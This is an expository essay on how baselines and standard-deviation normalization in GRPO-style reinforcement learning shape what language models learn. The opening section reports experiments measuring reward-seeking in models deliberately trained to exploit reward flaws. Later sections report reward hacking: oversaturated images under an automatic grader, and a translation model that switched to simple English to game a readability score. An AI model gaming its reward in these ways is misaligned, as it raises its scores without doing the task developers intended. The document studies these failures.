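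To check the method, they measured models that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in their rewards. In one of these, based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports a much smaller shift in a second such model, which had also learned cheating less thoroughly.

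This is good evidence that reward-seeking can grow during reinforcement learning, and it weakens any reading of Turner on which reward-seeking never grows. But it doesn't show that growth is the normal result. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the finding with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after training on rewards that a program can check.

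The two results can both be right. The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that reward-seeking will appear in some training runs and not in others, depending on how varied the tasks are. The measurement can also fail, because a model that doesn't apply a belief to its task will look indifferent to that belief. Højmark and colleagues found that in some test environments their models seldom recalled the beliefs the documents had given them. The Olmo experiment was also a course project on a single family of models. It is a reason not to generalise from o3, but much weaker evidence that reward-seeking is rare.

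Neither experiment shows whether a relative baseline makes any difference, since both followed existing training runs and neither compared baselines. In principle, a model might come to care about beating its own average instead of about reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the general point that the assumptions behind reward-seeking also make several similar goals plausible, and this would be one of them.

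Training on single responses can't distinguish a model that values reward from one that values beating its own average on each question. A response doesn't affect the scores of the other responses in its group, so it can raise its advantage only by raising its reward. The two models would behave differently if they could choose their own questions. Given the choice between a question it gets right 90 percent of the time and one it gets right 10 percent of the time, the model that values reward would choose the easier one. The other model would have no preference, because its expected advantage is zero on both.

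## What happens when the baseline is too low or too high

A training run follows sampled updates rather than their average, and the baseline determines which sampled responses become more likely. When the baseline is below almost every reward, nearly anything the agent tries becomes more likely, including mistakes, so the agent settles early. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call this "committal" behaviour in *Beyond variance reduction*. A baseline above almost every reward makes nearly anything the agent tries less likely, so it keeps exploring, which they call "non-committal" behaviour.

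### Equal averages and equal noise

This is easiest to see in a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of a few options, called arms, and receives that arm's reward. Suppose two arms give rewards of 1 and 0, and the agent currently picks each half the time. Chung and colleagues mostly used natural policy gradient, a variant of REINFORCE that accounts for how strongly each weight affects the policy. In a bandit, this amounts to dividing each advantage by the probability of the chosen arm. The table gives the resulting change in the better arm's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other arm's), before multiplying by the step size.

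| Arm chosen | Baseline of −1 | Baseline of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better arm (reward 1) | +4 | −2 |
| Worse arm (reward 0) | −2 | +4 |

With either baseline, the change is +4 or −2 with equal probability, so the average is +1 and the variance is 9. The baselines differ in which choice leads to the harmful step of −2. With a baseline of −1, that step follows a choice of the worse arm and makes the agent more likely to choose it again. With a baseline of 2, it follows a choice of the better arm and makes the agent more likely to try the worse one, but choosing the worse arm then produces the +4 step, which pushes the agent back toward the better arm.

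These two baselines are equally noisy only while the agent picks each arm half the time. To keep the noise equal throughout training, Chung and colleagues took the baseline that minimizes it, recalculated that baseline as the policy changed, and shifted it up or down by the same amount. They proved that in the two-armed bandit, a downward shift of more than 1 can trap the agent on the worse arm. With an equal upward shift, the agent's probability of choosing the better arm is certain to get arbitrarily close to 1, though it may not stay close.

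### Three arms and four rooms

The main demonstration used a bandit with three arms worth 1, 0.7 and 0. The agent started with a probability of about 88 percent on the worst arm, 12 percent on the middle one and 0.6 percent on the best. The researchers plotted 15 runs for each baseline. When they lowered the minimum-variance baseline by 1/2, the agent quickly settled on a single arm, which in some runs was the one worth 0.7. When they instead raised it by 1/2, every run ended at the best arm, though sometimes more slowly.

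Some runs also ended at the middle arm with the minimum-variance baseline itself. This baseline can be lower than 0.7, in which case choosing the middle arm makes the agent more likely to choose it again. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 would be noisier, but it gives a positive advantage only to the best arm, and Chung and colleagues proved that it leads to the best arm with probability 1. Choosing such a baseline requires knowing roughly what the two best arms are worth.

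The agent's starting probabilities also matter. When they were equal, the agent did very well with the minimum-variance baseline but still failed in some runs with the lowered one. With the raised baseline, it found the best arm in every run, but its rewards fluctuated more.

The researchers saw a similar pattern in a grid of four rooms, where the nearer rooms held goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 and the furthest held one worth 1. Agents with lower baselines lost variety in their actions sooner and tended to earn less. With the baseline lowered by 1, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Agents with higher baselines earned more but never fully settled on the best route.

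### How early luck confirms itself

Chung and colleagues also ran the two-armed bandit 100 times, for 200 steps each, with a fixed baseline of −1 and three step sizes. The agent got stuck on the worse arm in 5 percent of runs at the smallest step size, 14 percent at the middle one and 22 percent at the largest. Both rewards are above −1, so choosing either arm makes the agent more likely to choose it again.

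Their Proposition 1 states that with any fixed baseline below 0 and any fixed step size, there is a positive probability that the agent chooses the worse arm forever. For example, suppose the step size is 0.5 and the agent starts with a 50 percent chance of choosing the better arm. If it chooses the worse arm first, that chance falls to 27 percent, and further choices of the worse arm lower it to 16, 9, 6 and then 3 percent. The chance shrinks so fast that about 24 percent of such agents never try the better arm.

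The average update favours the better arm at each of these steps. But that average includes a large step that the agent takes only after choosing the better arm, and an unlucky agent soon stops choosing it. The agent's choices determine the data it learns from, which then affect its next choices. Chung and colleagues showed that natural policy gradient avoids this problem and reaches the best arm with any bounded baseline if a separate policy picks the arms, tries each of them often enough, and the program reweights the results to correct for how that policy chose.

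### How fast is too fast

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, introduced a measure of this behaviour, the committal rate. Imagine that the agent happens to sample the same action a at every step, and let πₜ(a) be the probability of that action after t steps. The committal rate κ is the largest power (strictly, the supremum) for which

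t^κ × (1 − πₜ(a))

stays bounded as t grows. A high rate means that the probability of doing anything else disappears quickly.

The threshold is a rate of 1. If the agent's chances of trying something else on successive steps are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, its chance of not having done so after n steps is 1/(n + 1). This falls to zero as n grows, so the agent is certain to try something else eventually. If the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of not having tried anything else stays above one half however long the agent continues.

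For natural policy gradient with positive rewards and no baseline, the committal rate is infinite, and Mei and colleagues proved that the agent can end up on any arm, even a poor one. They also found that an algorithm with no outside information about which action is best can be guaranteed to reach the best policy only if its shortfall in reward shrinks no faster than 1/t. An algorithm that learns faster sometimes fails to reach it.

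According to *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), a value baseline, which is the expected reward of the current policy, reduces the committal rate of natural policy gradient to 1. As the agent concentrates on one arm, its expected reward approaches that arm's reward, so the advantage of choosing the arm again shrinks. Suppose an agent chooses an arm worth 0.7 on 99 percent of steps and an arm worth 0 on the rest. Its expected reward is 0.693, so the usual arm has an advantage of only 0.007, compared with 0.7 without a baseline. If the other arm is worth 1 instead, the expected reward is 0.703 and the usual arm's advantage is −0.003.

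With this baseline, natural policy gradient reaches the best policy with probability 1. The proof uses the exact expected reward, which a real agent has to estimate, and *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) calls the baseline unrealistic. If rewards are noisy, the proof also needs a step size that depends on the arms' true average rewards. Convergence can also be very slow. In one simulation with 20 arms and noisy rewards, the agent started with an 88 percent chance of choosing the second-best arm, worth 0.95, and needed about 8 million updates to move to the best one, worth 0.97.

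Ordinary REINFORCE is safer than natural policy gradient because it doesn't divide by the probability of the chosen action. Chung and colleagues proved that in the two-armed bandit it reaches the better arm with any bounded baseline. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that in bandits it reaches the best policy almost surely at any constant learning rate. So a low baseline can delay ordinary REINFORCE but can't trap it forever, as it can natural policy gradient. The delay can still matter because training stops at some point. In Chung and colleagues' three-armed experiments, some runs of ordinary REINFORCE with a low baseline hadn't found the best arm by the end. In the four rooms, though, shifting the baseline up or down made little difference to ordinary REINFORCE.

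This is fairly reassuring about language models that learn from fresh samples. A group mean is a noisy estimate of the value baseline, but it always lies between the lowest and highest rewards in the group.

### When the samples are old

To save time, many training programs reuse answers from an older copy of the model. The invariance proof then no longer applies, and the baseline changes even the average update. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out where learning ends in this case. Their method increases

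J(π) = E_μ[(r(y) − V) log π(y)]

where μ is the policy that wrote the answers, π is the policy in training and V is the baseline. Lowering V by δ adds δ E_μ[log π(y)], which is largest when the new policy copies the old one. A low baseline therefore adds some imitation of the old policy, as *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) also points out.

Suppose that every possible answer has its own adjustable score, and that a higher score means a higher probability. Each update then changes the score of answer y in proportion to

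μ(y)(r(y) − V) − (V^μ − V) π(y)

where V^μ is the old policy's average reward. The term μ(y)(r(y) − V) is a constant push from the old samples. When V is below V^μ, the term (V^μ − V) π(y) acts as a brake that gets stronger as the answer becomes more likely. Learning then settles on

π(y) = max(μ(y)(r(y) − V) − τ, 0) / (V^μ − V)

with the constant τ set so that the probabilities add up to 1. When V equals V^μ, the brake disappears and the answer with the largest push takes all the probability (barring ties). This need not be the best answer, because the push also depends on how often the old policy gave that answer.

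Suppose the old policy's answers earn rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The average reward is 0.52.

| | Answer worth 1 | Answer worth 0.7 | Answer worth 0 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Final policy, baseline −0.5 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Final policy, baseline 0 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Final policy, baseline 0.52 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

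With a baseline of 0.52, the push is larger on the middle answer (0.6 × 0.18 = 0.108) than on the best one (0.1 × 0.48 = 0.048), so the best answer disappears and later rounds can't recover it. With a baseline of 0, the best answer's probability rises to 0.19, and then to 0.25 if the new policy generates the next batch.

With old samples, a high baseline makes an agent settle too early. When an agent learns from its own current choices, an answer that loses probability soon stops appearing, so the updates against it stop too. But a fixed set of old samples keeps supplying the same failures, and each update against them moves more probability to the remaining answers.

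Arnal and colleagues found that in a bandit with 100 arms, the final policy kept many arms when the baseline was below the old policy's average reward of about 0.54, but only one when it was at or above that average. They then trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The copy of the model that wrote the answers was up to 250 updates out of date. Accuracy tended to improve as the baseline rose towards the group mean, but training collapsed when the baseline reached or passed it. On Llama 8B, all seven runs with the plain group mean collapsed, while a baseline 0.1 lower made training more stable. A lag of 250 updates is long, so these results are weak evidence that a group-mean baseline is dangerous when the answers come from a nearly up-to-date copy.

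In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) interpret the lowered baseline as pessimism, a standard precaution when an agent learns from a fixed set of data. The agent avoids relying on high estimates for answers that the data barely cover. Their proofs assume a penalty for drifting from a reference model. With the group mean as the baseline, their guarantee needs data that cover every policy the agent might adopt. With a slightly lower baseline, the agent does about as well as any policy that the data cover well. The amount by which their proof lowers the baseline shrinks as the data grow.

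*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) argues that lowering the baseline guarantees stability in general only if it is lowered to the worst reward. The worst answers then have an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from them. But Arnal and colleagues' experiments suggest that a much smaller reduction can help. A baseline 0.1 below the mean still gives wrong answers a negative advantage on most questions.

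### Do models need their failures?

The baseline also divides the weight of an update between successes and failures. In the group of four with one right answer, the group mean of 0.25 gives each side a total weight of 0.75. Lowering the baseline to 0.05 gives success 0.95 and failure 0.15, while raising it to 0.45 gives success 0.55 and failure 1.35. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives a general formula in which a right answer has an advantage of 1 − p − δ and a wrong one has −(p + δ), where p is the share of answers that are right and p + δ is the baseline. Multiplying all negative advantages by a constant below 1 also reduces the weight of failures, and *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) describes this as closely related to lowering the baseline when rewards are binary.

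Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* by setting every negative advantage in GRPO to zero. They trained three small models on 1,800 school mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem. They also trained the models with a simpler REINFORCE method, once with group-relative advantages and once with raw rewards, which is equivalent to a baseline of zero. The scores are percentages of correct answers on new problems of the same kind.

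| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO, positive advantages only | REINFORCE, group-relative | REINFORCE, raw rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 41.5 | 50.9 | 35.6 | 53.1 | 44.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 61.1 | 71.0 | 70.6 | 72.7 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 37.9 | 43.0 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 41.1 |

Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is essential. That is a strong conclusion from these numbers, since removing it did serious damage only to the smallest model. The mathematics also gives a reason to expect modest effects. If rewards are purely right or wrong, and leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, the average update from right answers alone is (1 − p) times the full one, where p is the model's success rate on that question. It points the same way on each question but is smaller where the model already does well. (The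 experiment also gave 0.1 for correct formatting, so even a wrong answer could have a positive advantage.)

Training on raw rewards did worse than training on group-relative advantages in all three models. This fits the idea of committal behaviour, because no reward was below zero and so no answer was directly discouraged. But a zero baseline also makes the updates noisier, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

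### An easily pleased person

An agent trained on fresh samples with a low baseline settles for a mediocre option because an early result beat that baseline. It then stops gathering the evidence that might change its choice, like someone who finds a tolerable restaurant on the first night in a new city and eats there every night afterwards.

The agent resembles the diner more in the result than in the cause. The diner stops looking because they are satisfied, whereas an agent whose rewards are far above its baseline gets large positive advantages, so it is changing quickly when it settles. This also differs from the simplest worry about complacency, that learning stops when results match the baseline. The value baseline matches the agent's expected reward exactly, and it is the one guaranteed to reach the best policy.

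An agent trained with a low baseline differs from a diner with low standards, who would keep those standards in the next city. The agent's baseline is gone once training ends, leaving a strong preference for one option. These results don't suggest that the agent would accept mediocre options elsewhere. The comparison fails completely when the agent learns from old samples, because raising the baseline then makes it settle sooner.

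## Dividing the advantage by the group's spread

Spread normalization, GRPO's division of the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, changes the trained objective. Changing the height of the baseline doesn't, as long as the model learns from fresh samples, though it can change where a training run ends up. If responses are scored only as right or wrong, the division only changes how much each question counts. With other kinds of reward, it can make a worse response more likely.

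### How much each question counts

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The expected reward is then p, so the average update without the division is the gradient ∇p. The rewards have a variance of p(1 − p). In a very large group, the standard deviation is therefore always close to √(p(1 − p)), and dividing every advantage by it gives

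average update = ∇p / √(p(1 − p))

The weight on the question, 1/√(p(1 − p)), is 2 when p is 0.5, 3.3 when p is 0.1 and 10 when p is 0.01. It is also 10 when p is 0.99, so the division upweights questions the model almost always gets right as much as those it almost always gets wrong. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) called this the question-level difficulty bias and introduced Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which drops the division.

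The trained objective is a function of p whose slope equals this weight. The slope of arcsin u is 1/√(1 − u²). Setting u = √p and multiplying by the slope of √p, which is 1/(2√p), gives

d/dp (2 arcsin √p) = 1/√(p(1 − p))

As Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, GRPO therefore increases roughly the average of 2 arcsin √p over the questions, while plain REINFORCE increases the average of p. Other ways of weighting answers give other functions of p. For example, dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives roughly the log-odds of a right answer.

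The arcsine curve is steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in the middle. Going from 1 to 2 percent success on a question adds 0.083 to the objective, about four times as much as going from 50 to 51 percent. The arcsine objective can therefore rank two policies differently from average success. Suppose one policy solves each of two questions 75 percent of the time, and another always solves the first question but solves the second only 48 percent of the time. The first policy has the higher average success, 75 percent against 74, but the second has the higher average of 2 arcsin √p, 2.34 against 2.09.

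The two objectives have the same optimal policy, which answers every question correctly every time. Davis and Recht note that a flexible enough model would have the same optimum under any increasing function of p, and they see no reason to prefer another function to p itself. The choice of objective matters when a model can't master every question or when training stops before it does, and at least one of these is nearly always the case.

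### What a small group can measure

A weight of 10 needs a very large group. A model with a 1 percent success rate seldom produces a right answer in eight attempts, and a group without one produces no update. When a single right answer does turn up among K attempts, its advantage is √(K − 1), which is 2.6 for eight attempts and 7.9 for 64. The formula that Davis and Recht derive for groups of any size gives these average weights:

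| Success rate | Very large group | 64 answers | 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 2.6 |

With eight answers, a question the model solves 1 percent of the time counts only about 1.4 times as much as one it solves half the time, rather than five times as much.

There is a further reason not to overstate the bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide to this kind of training, describes the formula as loudest on the prompts that are almost decided. That is true of individual advantages but not of the whole update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that when k of K answers are right, the GRPO update on that prompt is exactly

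σ × (average eligibility of the right answers − average eligibility of the wrong ones)

where σ is the standard deviation, √(k(K − k))/K. Without the division, the multiplier is σ² instead. For eight answers, σ is 0.5 when four are right and 0.33 when one is right. The even split has the larger multiplier either way, but the lopsided group gets 66 percent as much with the division and 44 percent as much without it. The division narrows the gap between contested questions and nearly decided ones, and doesn't reverse it.

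Bay and Yearick estimated the effect of this division on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems with measured success rates. In the large-group limit, very easy and very hard problems contribute 24.7 percent of the update with the division, up from 13.9 percent without it. Most of the update still comes from the problems in between.

### When the answers are nearly equal

Suppose a grader gives four answers 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.50. The mean is 0.5025 and the standard deviation about 0.0043, so the third answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 0 give exactly the same advantages. Without the division, the advantages in the first group would be a hundred times smaller than those in the second. In a group of two, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes, only the sign of the difference survives. (A rare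 jackpot of 100 also counts for no more than a win of 1, which matters if an agent can gamble.)

A gap of 0.01 might reflect a real difference in quality or a grading error. Random errors make the updates noisier, but they don't favour any kind of answer in the long run. A small consistent bias is more worrying. If a grader gives an extra 0.01 to answers that sound confident, then whenever a group's answers are otherwise equal, sounding confident earns as large an advantage as being the only one to solve a hard problem. Some programs add a small constant to the standard deviation before dividing, but this helps only when the spread is about as small as the constant.

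This could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at what the score should measure. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, found a likely case in the image generator FLUX.1-dev. They trained it with GRPO on scores from automatic graders, using eight images per prompt. With the grader HPSv2, scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated, and quality collapsed around step 160. With another grader, UnifiedReward, the images grew unnaturally dark. Wang and colleagues blame an "illusory advantage", in which dividing by the spread turns trivial differences between similar images into large updates. Consistent with this explanation, HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered than UnifiedReward's, and the images deteriorated sooner under HPSv2.

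To fix this, they compare the images in pairs and use each image's win rate as its reward. Much of the darkening disappeared even when they kept UnifiedReward as the grader and only converted its scores into win rates. A grader built for pairwise comparison did better still.

I doubt that amplification is the whole explanation, because the remedy still divides by the standard deviation. The normalized advantages in a group have a standard deviation of 1 whether they start as scores or as win rates, and eight images with almost identical scores can still have win rates from 0 to 1, so small differences still produce large updates. Win rates do remove the size of the winner's lead, so an image that exploits a flaw in the grader and scores far above the rest gains little extra. Wang and colleagues report no run that only dropped the division, which would have been a more direct test.

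### Overconfident predictions

Bereket and Leskovec ran that test on a different problem. They trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome that depended partly on chance. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the model reports the true probability, so exaggerating lowers the expected reward.

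Their first experiment used 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability of "yes". The model was a table that chose one of 99 predictions, from 1 to 99 percent, for each category. In the second experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, predicted whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in cells. The researchers measured calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability and how often the outcome occurred.

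GRPO's calibration error on the simulated questions was 0.239, compared with 0.002 for GRPO without dividing by the group's spread. On the gene data, the errors were 0.292 and 0.036. RLOO and PPO, which also don't divide by the spread, had errors of 0.005 or less on the simulated questions and 0.040 or less on the gene data. In the simulation, GRPO pushed the prediction to 99 percent for every category with a true probability above one half and to 1 percent for every category below it. When the researchers counted only whether each prediction was on the correct side of 50 percent, all the methods did about equally well. The gene results come from genes that were absent from training, so the model had learned a general tendency to make overconfident predictions.

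For example, suppose the true probability of "yes" is 0.7, and the model gives a group of two responses, 0.7 and 0.8. The grader scores both against the same outcome. The table gives the advantage for the exaggerated prediction of 0.8.

| Outcome | How often | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 70% | +0.067 | +1 |
| No | 30% | −0.203 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.014 | +0.4 |

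The exaggerated prediction gains a little when the answer is "yes" and loses much more when it is "no". Without dividing by the group's spread, the losses outweigh the gains, so the prediction becomes less likely, as it should. Dividing makes every gain and loss the same size, so the prediction becomes more likely because it gains more often than it loses.

In larger groups, the strength of this bias depends on the policy, which creates a feedback loop. When the model's predictions cover the whole range evenly, the rewards are about as spread out after a "yes" as after a "no", and the division does little harm. Once the predictions gather around 0.7, the rewards are more spread out after a "no" than after a "yes". The division then shrinks the penalties for overconfidence more than the gains from it, so the predictions rise and the imbalance grows. Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar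 bias for another standard reward, based on squared error, but did not train models on it.

This change is more serious than the arcsine weighting. On a mathematics question with a fixed answer, dividing by the spread changes the size of the average update but not its direction. Here the spread depends on chance outcomes that all the responses share, and the division reverses the average update. The method may therefore be a poor choice for teaching models to report their uncertainty, or to predict experiments and human preferences.

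### Several rewards at once

Developers often add several rewards together. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a short one earns 0.1, and a safety grader adds a score that varies by only 0.02 on ordinary requests. In each row of the table, one of four answers scores higher than the other three, which tie.

| Question | The better answer's edge | Its advantage without the division | With the division |
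|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem | Right (1 point) | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Easy problem, all four right | Shorter (0.1) | 0.075 | 1.73 |
| Easy and harmless, all right and short | Higher safety score (0.02) | 0.015 | 1.73 |

The developer made correctness worth ten times as much as brevity. After the division, being short on an easy problem counts as much as being right on a hard one. How much each reward counts in practice depends on which rewards vary within a group, and this changes as the model improves. Once a model has learned to solve most of its problems, it gets large updates for any reward that still varies among its answers.

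When several rewards are added together, the one that varies most within a group has the most influence on the advantage. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) showed in *MO-GRPO* that if the rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the sum. With standard deviations of 5 and 1, the correlations are 0.98 and 0.20. An agent trained on this sum would learn mostly from the first reward, even if the developer considered them equally important.

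Ichihara and colleagues saw an example of this when they trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and the other readability, and the readability scores varied more. A Llama model trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence with a readability score of 0.99. Their method, MO-GRPO, divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding the rewards together. The last column of the table gives the share of comparisons in which another language model, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the trained model's translation to the original model's.

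| Training of the Llama model | Accuracy score | Readability score | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO (no division) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Dropping the division helped in this case but didn't solve the problem, and in English-to-Chinese translation the same model did slightly worse with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO. These results make sense because the division scales all the rewards within a group by the same factor, while the imbalance comes from adding up rewards with different spreads. The division causes a separate problem by making minor rewards as important as major ones in groups where only the minor ones vary.

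Liu, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) arrived at nearly the same method as MO-GRPO by a different argument in *GDPO*. They considered two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one response earns nothing and the other satisfies one reward, GRPO gives advantages of about −0.71 and 0.71 (using the K − 1 version of the standard deviation). If the second response satisfies both rewards, the advantages are the same. Normalizing each reward separately and then adding gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case, so satisfying both rewards counts for more. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch.

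In one comparison, a small Qwen model had to call software tools correctly and in the required format. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8 percent accuracy and produced the correct format 80.7 percent of the time, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 percent for GRPO. Without the division, GRPO averaged 29.3 percent accuracy and produced the correct format 0 percent of the time. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward only from 0 to 1. The division had probably kept the format reward effective by giving it full-sized advantages in groups where correctness didn't vary. The same effect that gives brevity too much weight in the table of three questions can therefore also stop a model from neglecting something the developer wants.

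Even normalizing each reward separately doesn't guarantee that a model follows the developer's priorities. When Liu and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems within a length limit, the models learned the easier length reward first, which hurt their accuracy. Cutting the weight on length to three quarters or a half barely changed how often one of the models exceeded the limit. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was right worked better. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, this raised the model's accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 percent with GDPO and from 50.2 to 53.3 percent with GRPO, though more answers exceeded the limit.

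Treating every reward alike also has a drawback. If safety scores within a group differ by a meaningless 0.01, normalizing the safety reward separately makes that difference count, even in groups where the answers also differ in correctness. Adding the raw scores would have left it negligible in those groups.

### A weaker pull towards the starting model

Developers penalize drift from the frozen starting model so that training doesn't give up sensible behaviour for a slightly higher score. In the usual formulation, training balances the reward r against this penalty and settles on a policy that multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty (and is unrelated to the β in prospect theory). How much more likely a response becomes therefore depends on how much better it is.

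GRPO settles on something different. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out the policies at which its average update is zero, ignoring the clipping of large changes. For large groups, the probability of a response y satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − (r(y) − average reward) / (βσ))

where π_ref is the starting policy and σ is the standard deviation of rewards under the final one. The form of the fraction, in place of an exponential, comes from the way GRPO calculates the penalty. The σ comes from the division, and it means that the effective strength of the penalty is β times σ. As the model concentrates on one response, its rewards vary less and the penalty weakens.

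Suppose a question has two possible answers, with rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, and the starting model gives the better one 10 percent of the time. Take β to be 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun cite as the default in a popular training library. According to their equation, the trained model gives the better answer 99.9 percent of the time. The result would be the same with rewards of 1 and 0, because with two answers the division cancels out the size of the gap. Without the division, the model would give the better answer about 13 percent of the time with rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, and about 96 percent of the time with rewards of 1 and 0.

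So the division can make the model almost always give an answer that the grader only mildly prefers, despite a penalty meant to prevent large changes for small gains. With groups of two, the effect is slightly weaker, and the model gives the better answer about 96 percent of the time for either gap. Vojnovic and Yun show that in this case GRPO's reward term depends only on how often one response beats another, as in methods that learn directly from pairwise preferences. Their analysis describes where training would settle if it ran long enough and the model could adjust to each question separately. Real runs may stop well short of that.

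### Why many programs still divide

The usual reason for dividing by the group's spread is that it makes advantages comparable across prompts whose rewards have different ranges, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Without the division, a grader that scores from 0 to 100 would produce updates a hundred times larger than one that scores from 0 to 1.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, give a more theoretical defence of dividing by the standard deviation when rewards are right-or-wrong. On a question the model nearly always or nearly never solves, the gradient changes slowly as the weights change, so a bigger step is safe. On a question it solves about half the time, the gradient can change quickly, and a big step might overshoot. Dividing by the standard deviation roughly adjusts the step size to match. They proved that GRPO has a better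 guaranteed rate of convergence than REINFORCE without the division when the standard deviation, averaged over questions and over training, is below 0.4. The proof assumes exact gradients, a single correct answer to each question, and questions that don't interfere with one another.

Dividing the advantage by the group's spread improved the results of a model with 1.5 billion parameters in experiments on mathematics problems, but made no statistically detectable difference for a model with 7 billion parameters. In simulated training on 6,000 prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled. This suggests that extra weight on hard questions can be useful, although the simulation treated every prompt as a separate yes-or-no unit and so left out most of the complexity of language models.

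Dividing seems reasonable when an automatic checker marks answers right or wrong, since the worst it can do there is give some questions too much weight. The case for it is much weaker when rewards are continuous, depend on chance or combine several aims. In such settings, Bereket and Leskovec found severe overconfidence, and Ichihara and colleagues' translation model stopped translating, though the division only partly caused that failure.

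Practice in 2026 is mixed. *Open Rubric System* (2026), which trains models on rewards from written criteria, and *SVoT* (2026), which trains them on spatial reasoning, give the GRPO formula with the division. *SVoT* also sets the drift penalty to zero, so Vojnovic and Yun's result doesn't apply to it. DeepSeek, the company that introduced the division, removed it for DeepSeek-V3.2, according to Liu and colleagues. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) use undivided RLOO advantages in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) builds on Dr. GRPO. Projects with several rewards have begun to adopt GDPO, including *Decomposer* (2026), which turns written music into computer programs, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which trains a model to use a search engine.

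## Groups in which every response scores alike, or all are poor

When every response in a group gets the same reward, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so GRPO's normalization would divide by zero.) The group then provides no signal for improving the agent, whether the responses are all excellent or all useless. This is the most literal version of the complacency worry.

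### How often it happens

Suppose a checker marks answers right or wrong and the model gets a question right with probability p. All K answers are right with probability p^K and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^K. The share of uniform groups is therefore

p^K + (1 − p)^K

which Bay and Yearick call the silent-group rate.

| Success rate | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
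| 0.5 | 0.8% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 17% | 2.8% | practically 0 |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 66% | 44% | 3.8% |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Real training runs include many questions that the model almost always gets wrong or almost always gets right. In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found that uniform groups made up 30 to 99 percent of each batch in two runs on mathematics problems. These groups were most common at the start, when the model failed at nearly everything, and near the end, when it had mastered many of the questions. In *Act Only When It Pays*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model and saw the share of mixed groups, those with at least one right and one wrong answer, fall to about 20 percent late in training.

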